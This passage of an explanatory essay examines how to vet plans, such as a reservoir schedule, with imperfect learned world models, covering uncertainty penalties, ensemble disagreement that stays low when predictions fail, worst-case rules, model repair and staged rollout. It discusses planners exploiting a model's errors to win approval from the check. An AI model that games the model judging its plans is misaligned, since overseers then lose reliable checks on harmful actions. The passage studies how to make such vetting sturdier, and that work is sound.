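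This advantage has limits. A model like those that predicted every attempt would fail would raise more alarms than people could investigate. Some alarms also can't be tested directly, since the operator can't fill the reservoirs and wait for a great storm. People can then check only parts of the predicted chain of events, such as whether the levee is as low as it is in the model. If they can neither confirm nor dismiss the alarm, the operator has to decide how much weight to give it, just as with a pass.

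### From tabletops to towns

None of these percentages applies to a reservoir schedule, let alone an economic policy. The robot tests last seconds or minutes, their outcomes are easy to see, and no one changes their behaviour because of the result. Most of the models predict video, so they have to get the contact between a gripper and a small object right, which a flood model doesn't need to do. A flood model's equations also keep track of the total volume of water, so it is unlikely to make a flood vanish the way a video model can make a fruit appear in a gripper.

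Large plans aren't necessarily harder to predict in every respect. The total damage across a valley may be easier to forecast than the fate of one house, just as a robot policy's average success is easier to predict than the result of a single attempt. The work on simulated human populations also found averages easier to predict than individuals.

The lack of failures in the data carries over more directly to rivers, power grids and banks. The people who run them try hard to prevent disasters, so their records consist mostly of years when things went well. A model fitted to those records, whether people wrote its equations or a machine learned them, can match every year without capturing what causes a collapse. Robotics researchers can add failures to their data by making a robot drop cups on purpose, but a river's operator can't deliberately flood towns and has to use examples from other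 valleys, where the levees, soils and residents are different.

Having too few failures also makes the model hard to test. The real humanoid in WorldFailBench failed in 22% to 72% of its runs, depending on the task and the policy, so 50 runs produced plenty of failures to compare. Even with 30 known failures, a measured catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The operator may have no recorded levee breaks from which to estimate a catch rate.

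## Methods that make the verdict more cautious

An operator who can't measure a flood model's catch rate can still make its approval harder to get. Most methods for doing this come from research on robots that learn from recorded data. They usually block some harmful plans but also reject some good ones, and all of them miss certain kinds of error.

### Penalising uncertainty

The simplest method lowers a plan's score wherever the model's prediction is doubtful. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies from recordings alone and replaced each reward r with

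r − λu,

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about that action in that state, and λ sets the price of being unsure. An unfamiliar action then helps a plan only if its predicted benefit exceeds the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now gives this as the generic formula for such methods.

Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, a plan's penalised total is never higher than its real total:

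1. The gap between the simulated and real totals is a discounted sum over the steps the plan takes in the model. Each term is the amount by which the model's error at that step changes the value of everything afterwards.
2. That change is at most the one-step error multiplied by the largest total a plan could still earn.
3. Subtracting at least this much at every step removes all the unearned optimism.

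The guarantee requires a large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a daily reward between 0 and 1, λ has to be 99. A day on which the model's probabilities could be off by one percentage point then loses 0.99, almost the most it can earn. In practice, researchers choose a λ that works, and they don't have a u that meets the condition either. For u, Yu and colleagues used the widest spread predicted by any of several neural networks, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

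The penalised method often worked anyway. In one test, it had to use recordings of a simulated cheetah running to produce a policy that made the cheetah jump while running. The policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recording and 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty. But on one dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, the penalised method scored 24, while imitating the recordings scored 112.

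*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. Wherever the model's one-step error can't be guaranteed to be below a set limit, the simulation moves permanently to a state called HALT, and the plan receives a large penalty at every later step. Kearns and Singh had earlier used a similar dead end for unknown states, but it gave zero reward rather than a penalty.

A hard boundary suits vetting better than a mild penalty, because enough revenue can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous day. Yu and colleagues defend the milder approach on the grounds that a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar situations. This makes sense for a robot that can stumble and recover, but not when one bad day can flood a town.

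Kidambi and colleagues point out that the boundary also excludes situations where the model is right but nobody can show it. The new reservoir schedule would reach HALT on the first October day when the water rose above the recorded levels, whether or not the schedule was dangerous.

A recent successor, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends a rollout at the boundary without adding a large loss. A vetting rule that counts floods would have to treat every rollout cut off this way as a failure, because one that stops the day before a flood would otherwise count as a year without a flood.

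Someone also has to choose the strength of the penalty, λ. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tried several values on a four-legged robot. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2 or above, the robot often just stood still. A value of 1 worked well, and the team then trained a walking policy entirely on recordings from the real robot and ran it on the hardware. However, they could identify the right penalty only by testing the policies outside the model, and the reservoir operator can't do that with a schedule that might flood a town.

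### When the uncertainty estimate stays low

A penalty helps only if u rises where the model is wrong. The usual way to estimate u is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions differ. Training pulls the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but they tend to diverge where data are sparse.

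Using disagreement to flag prediction errors works best close to the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement and prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.678 when the test data came from policies trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when it came from random behaviour.

A spread can rank errors correctly and still be far too small. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published version of the four-legged robot's model. At 100 steps, the spread ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread had been the right size.

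One cause was that the code started every network's next step from the average of all their predictions, so their separate errors never built up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. Rescaling the spread corrected the share within one standard deviation but not the share within two, so the spread still understated large errors. The study covers one robot with one gait, but the difference between ranking errors and estimating their size matters for any vetting rule. An operator choosing between two schedules might need only the ranking, but one who refuses any schedule that could plausibly bring the river within half a metre of a levee needs to know how large the error could be.

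Disagreement between networks can also fall during a long rollout while the predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran a common type of learned model for 50 steps on four simulated control tasks, starting from unfamiliar states. Disagreement began high and quickly fell to its normal level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards situations that were common in training, and the predicted rewards were too high. A learned flood model might similarly start with unusually full reservoirs in October, drift back to ordinary levels within a few simulated weeks, and then predict a winter typical of the old schedule, with all the networks agreeing.

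Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a simulated robot that pushed a T-shaped block. Its networks had learned from data with a single level of friction. When the researchers made the floor slippery partway through, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal size, but disagreement among the networks fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

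They traced the failure to the networks making little use of how the block moves from one image to the next, which is what reveals a slippery floor. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help, since none of them would use that motion. The experiment involved one task and three briefly trained networks, though the fully trained published model didn't use the block's motion either.

Rivers change in similar ways. If a wildfire bakes the hillsides so hard that rain runs straight off them, the rainfall and reservoir readings may look the same as before. Flood forecasts from networks fitted to earlier years could then agree closely and still be much too low.

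### Models with separate origins

Two models built by different teams from different data provide a stronger check than two networks trained on the same records. Suppose two flood models each catch 70% of harmful schedules, which is too few in the earlier example to justify acting on a pass. If their misses are independent, the two models together catch 91%.

Now suppose both models use the same levee survey, and errors in the survey make both miss the same 20% of harmful schedules. If their other misses are independent, the pair catches only about 79%, just below the 80% the operator needed, even though each model is as good as before. Wang and colleagues call this kind of joint failure a common-mode failure.

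When the models disagree, the operator should find out why before combining their results. If one model predicts that a levee will break and the other that it will hold, their average might show moderate damage, which is unlikely under either model. The cause may be something a surveyor can check, such as a 40-centimetre difference between the levee heights used in the two models.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because both teams may have made the same mistake, such as leaving out new houses on the low fields.

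### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning scores each plan by its result in the least favourable of a set of models. If J(π, m) is the total that plan π earns in model m, the planner looks for the π that makes

the minimum of J(π, m) over all models m in the set

as large as possible. A vetting version would pass a plan only if it is acceptable in every model. The design by Dalrymple and colleagues does something similar when it lets a world model return a range of probabilities and requires the plan to be safe across all of them.

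The rule for combining the models can matter as much as the models themselves. Suppose the operator compares three schedules under three assumptions. The table gives each schedule's average yearly gain over the current schedule, in millions of dollars, after subtracting flood damage:

| Schedule | Levees as surveyed | Weaker levees | Heavier storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the extra water | +10 | −30 | −8 |
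| Half the extra water | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Current schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If engineers are 90% confident in the survey and give the other two columns 5% each, holding all the extra water has the best average result, $7.1 million. Worst-case planning leads to the current schedule, because either of the others could lose money. A third rule is to choose the schedule whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between a schedule's result and the best result available under the same assumption. The largest regret is $30 million for holding all the extra water, $10 million for the current schedule and $5 million for holding half, so this rule leads to holding half.

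Robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, is meant for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each candidate plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. They then look for what the plan's failures have in common. For example, they might find that holding half the extra water fails mainly when the levees are at least 40 centimetres lower than surveyed and a large storm comes before December. The operator could then measure the levees again or start filling the reservoirs later.

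Researchers are applying similar ideas to learned models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticises existing methods for penalising doubtful predictions one at a time. Its method instead treats the whole model as uncertain and considers how that uncertainty affects the long-run total.

None of these methods protects against a possibility that every model in the set leaves out. Pindyck's objection to Monte Carlo runs applies here, because a thousand versions of the wrong equation can all leave out the same disaster. The zeros in the table are only a baseline, so the operator should also run the current schedule through the same models and look at its actual damage.

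Requiring every model to approve a schedule gets more expensive as models are added, because the rule refuses more harmless schedules. If each of five models wrongly refuses 10% of harmless schedules, and their mistakes are independent, the rule will refuse 41% of them. With ten models, it will refuse 65%. If each harmless schedule would have earned $10 million, the five-model rule costs an average of $4.1 million per harmless schedule submitted.

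### Repairing the model

All these methods leave the model's errors in place. RENEW, the method from Bhamidipaty and colleagues that asks which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic, tries to remove them. It works in rounds:

1. An ensemble of networks identifies the starting states where predictions disagree most.
2. The model generates pairs of imagined moves from those states.
3. A labeller picks the more realistic move in each pair.
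4. Training makes the chosen move more probable in the model and the rejected one less so.
5. The program measures disagreement again and repeats the process.

Step 4 uses the model's log-probabilities for two moves, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, to predict which move the labeller will prefer. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)). Training then adjusts the model to make the labeller's actual choices as probable as possible.

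In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, RENEW raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 comparisons. With starting states chosen at random, the same number of comparisons raised it only to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random selection made it worse. But each comparison carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

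The labeller in these experiments was a program that had access to the true rules, so the results don't show how well human labellers would do. The remaining errors could also add up over a plan. If a plan's moves are typical and the errors are independent, a model that gets 97.2% of moves right has a 43% chance of getting 30 in a row right.

The larger problem for the river is that Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to fix only obvious errors and explicitly exclude "nuanced physical laws such as fluid dynamics". RENEW also bases its questions on disagreement among its networks, so those questions may never cover an error that every network shares.

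### Correcting the simulation with real tests

A few real tests can show how far a simulator's average is off. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulated trial of the same task under the same conditions. They then calculate

corrected average = average of the simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) in the pairs.

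Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired tests, it succeeds 96% of the time in simulation and 84% of the time in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 12 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 95 − 12, or 83%.

The uncertainty depends on how many disagreements run in each direction. If there are six, and in all of them the simulator predicted success but the robot failed, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. If there are ten, with eight in that direction and two in which the simulator predicted failure but the robot succeeded, the margin is about 12 points. The 50 real tests alone would give 84% with a margin of about 10 points, so in the second case adding the 1,000 simulations makes the estimate less precise.

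Badithela and colleagues found the same dependence with a real robot arm. They ran 60 paired tests on objects such as toy food and used a statistical method that stays valid for small samples. Where real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, adding simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise estimate by over 25%. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at about −0.05. Running more simulations helped only up to a point, because the small number of pairs limited how precisely the team could measure the simulator's bias. The team also had to choose the real tests at random from the conditions they cared about, because a correction based only on easy cases would be right only for easy cases.

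This method works well for estimating an ordinary success rate, but estimating the rate of rare disasters takes far more pairs. Even if 50 pairs showed no disagreement, by the rule of three the simulator could still miss a failure in up to 6% of runs, far above the 1 in 500 (0.2%) at which approving a reservoir schedule breaks even.

Operators can't collect pairs of simulated and real outcomes for an irreversible plan, because observing the real outcome would mean letting the event that the check was supposed to prevent happen. An operator can compare predicted and measured river levels on ordinary days and correct the model's average error, but this won't show how wrong the model is about a storm that overtops the levees.

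### Stages, monitoring and a way back

An operator can also rely less on the model by approving a plan in stages. Shorter stages make it easier to stay within the safe horizon derived in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, and each stage produces real measurements before the next decision.

Those measurements can reveal errors that an ensemble misses. In the slippery-floor experiment, Khan and Šiljak also measured the difference between each one-step prediction and what the robot's camera showed next. This difference roughly doubled when the floor changed, even though disagreement within the ensemble fell. It rose to about five times its normal size after an unexpected shove to the block. Berger and colleagues also found that their models predicted rewards accurately when the models received fresh observations at every step.

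The operator has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. An alarm that goes off on 5% of normal days would sound about 18 times a year, and people would soon start ignoring it. Raising the threshold so that it goes off on only 1 normal day in 1,000, or about once in three years, would make it miss smaller errors. A gauge also can't show seepage under a levee, so the operator would need instruments that measure water pressure inside it.

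Measurements arrive only after the action, so they prevent harm only if there is time to respond. The operator can build that time into the plan. Suppose the new schedule stores an extra 30 million cubic metres of water, and the river can safely carry away 5 million a day on top of its normal flow. Returning to the old level would take six days. If storm forecasts are reliable only three days ahead, the operator should store no more than 15 million extra, so that the model has to be right only about the next three days instead of the whole winter.

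This arrangement depends on the forecast, the gates and the channel downstream all working when the operator needs them. It also gives little protection against failures without warning signs, such as a levee that holds at one level and collapses ten centimetres higher. Some plans also become harder to reverse over time. For example, once people have built houses on the low fields, going back to the old schedule would flood those houses every few years.

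### Applying the methods to the reservoir

The operator could apply these methods to the new schedule in the following order:

1. **Stop at unfamiliar conditions.** The flood model halts every rollout at the first combination of water level, season and soil moisture outside the historical record. This enforces premise 1, that past accuracy carries over, by refusing to rely on the model where it has no record. It also supports premise 5, that the plan was not selected for the model's errors, because the planner can't gain from conditions that nobody has checked. The full schedule fails in October. The planner then submits one that holds half the extra water, a level the reservoirs once reached when a gate broke.
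2. **Run a second model.** Another team supplies a flood model with its own levee survey and rainfall records, which the planner has never used. This supports premise 5. If the second model also calculates seepage, it supports premise 4, that the judge can see the harm.
3. **Vary the assumptions.** The operator runs the schedule with several damage curves and several assumptions about extreme storms. Premises 2 and 3 require the right scale of harm and the right frequency of disasters. Nobody can settle either, but the operator can refuse a schedule that passes only under favourable assumptions.
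4. **Look for unrealistic rollouts.** Hydrologists compare pairs of simulated winters and ask which is more believable. This gives some further support to premise 5, though only against errors large enough for them to see.
5. **Compare predictions with the river.** Paired measurements on ordinary days correct the model's average error. They support premise 1 for everyday flows but not for great storms.
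6. **Start small and keep a way back.** The operator stores only as much extra water as the river can carry away within the three-day forecast, and installs pressure instruments in the levees. Shorter predictions make premise 1 easier to satisfy, and the instruments support premise 4 by detecting seepage that the simulation may leave out.

The last step can change the calculation more than a better simulator. Holding half the extra water might earn $5 million instead of $10 million. If the operator can lower the reservoirs in time to prevent nine out of ten disasters, a harmful schedule costs an average of $500 million instead of $5 billion. Approval then breaks even when about 1 in 100 schedules is harmful, which was the rate assumed before any simulation. But if lowering the reservoirs prevents only half the disasters, the break-even rate is again about 1 in 500, and the simulation still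 has to catch about 80% of harmful schedules.
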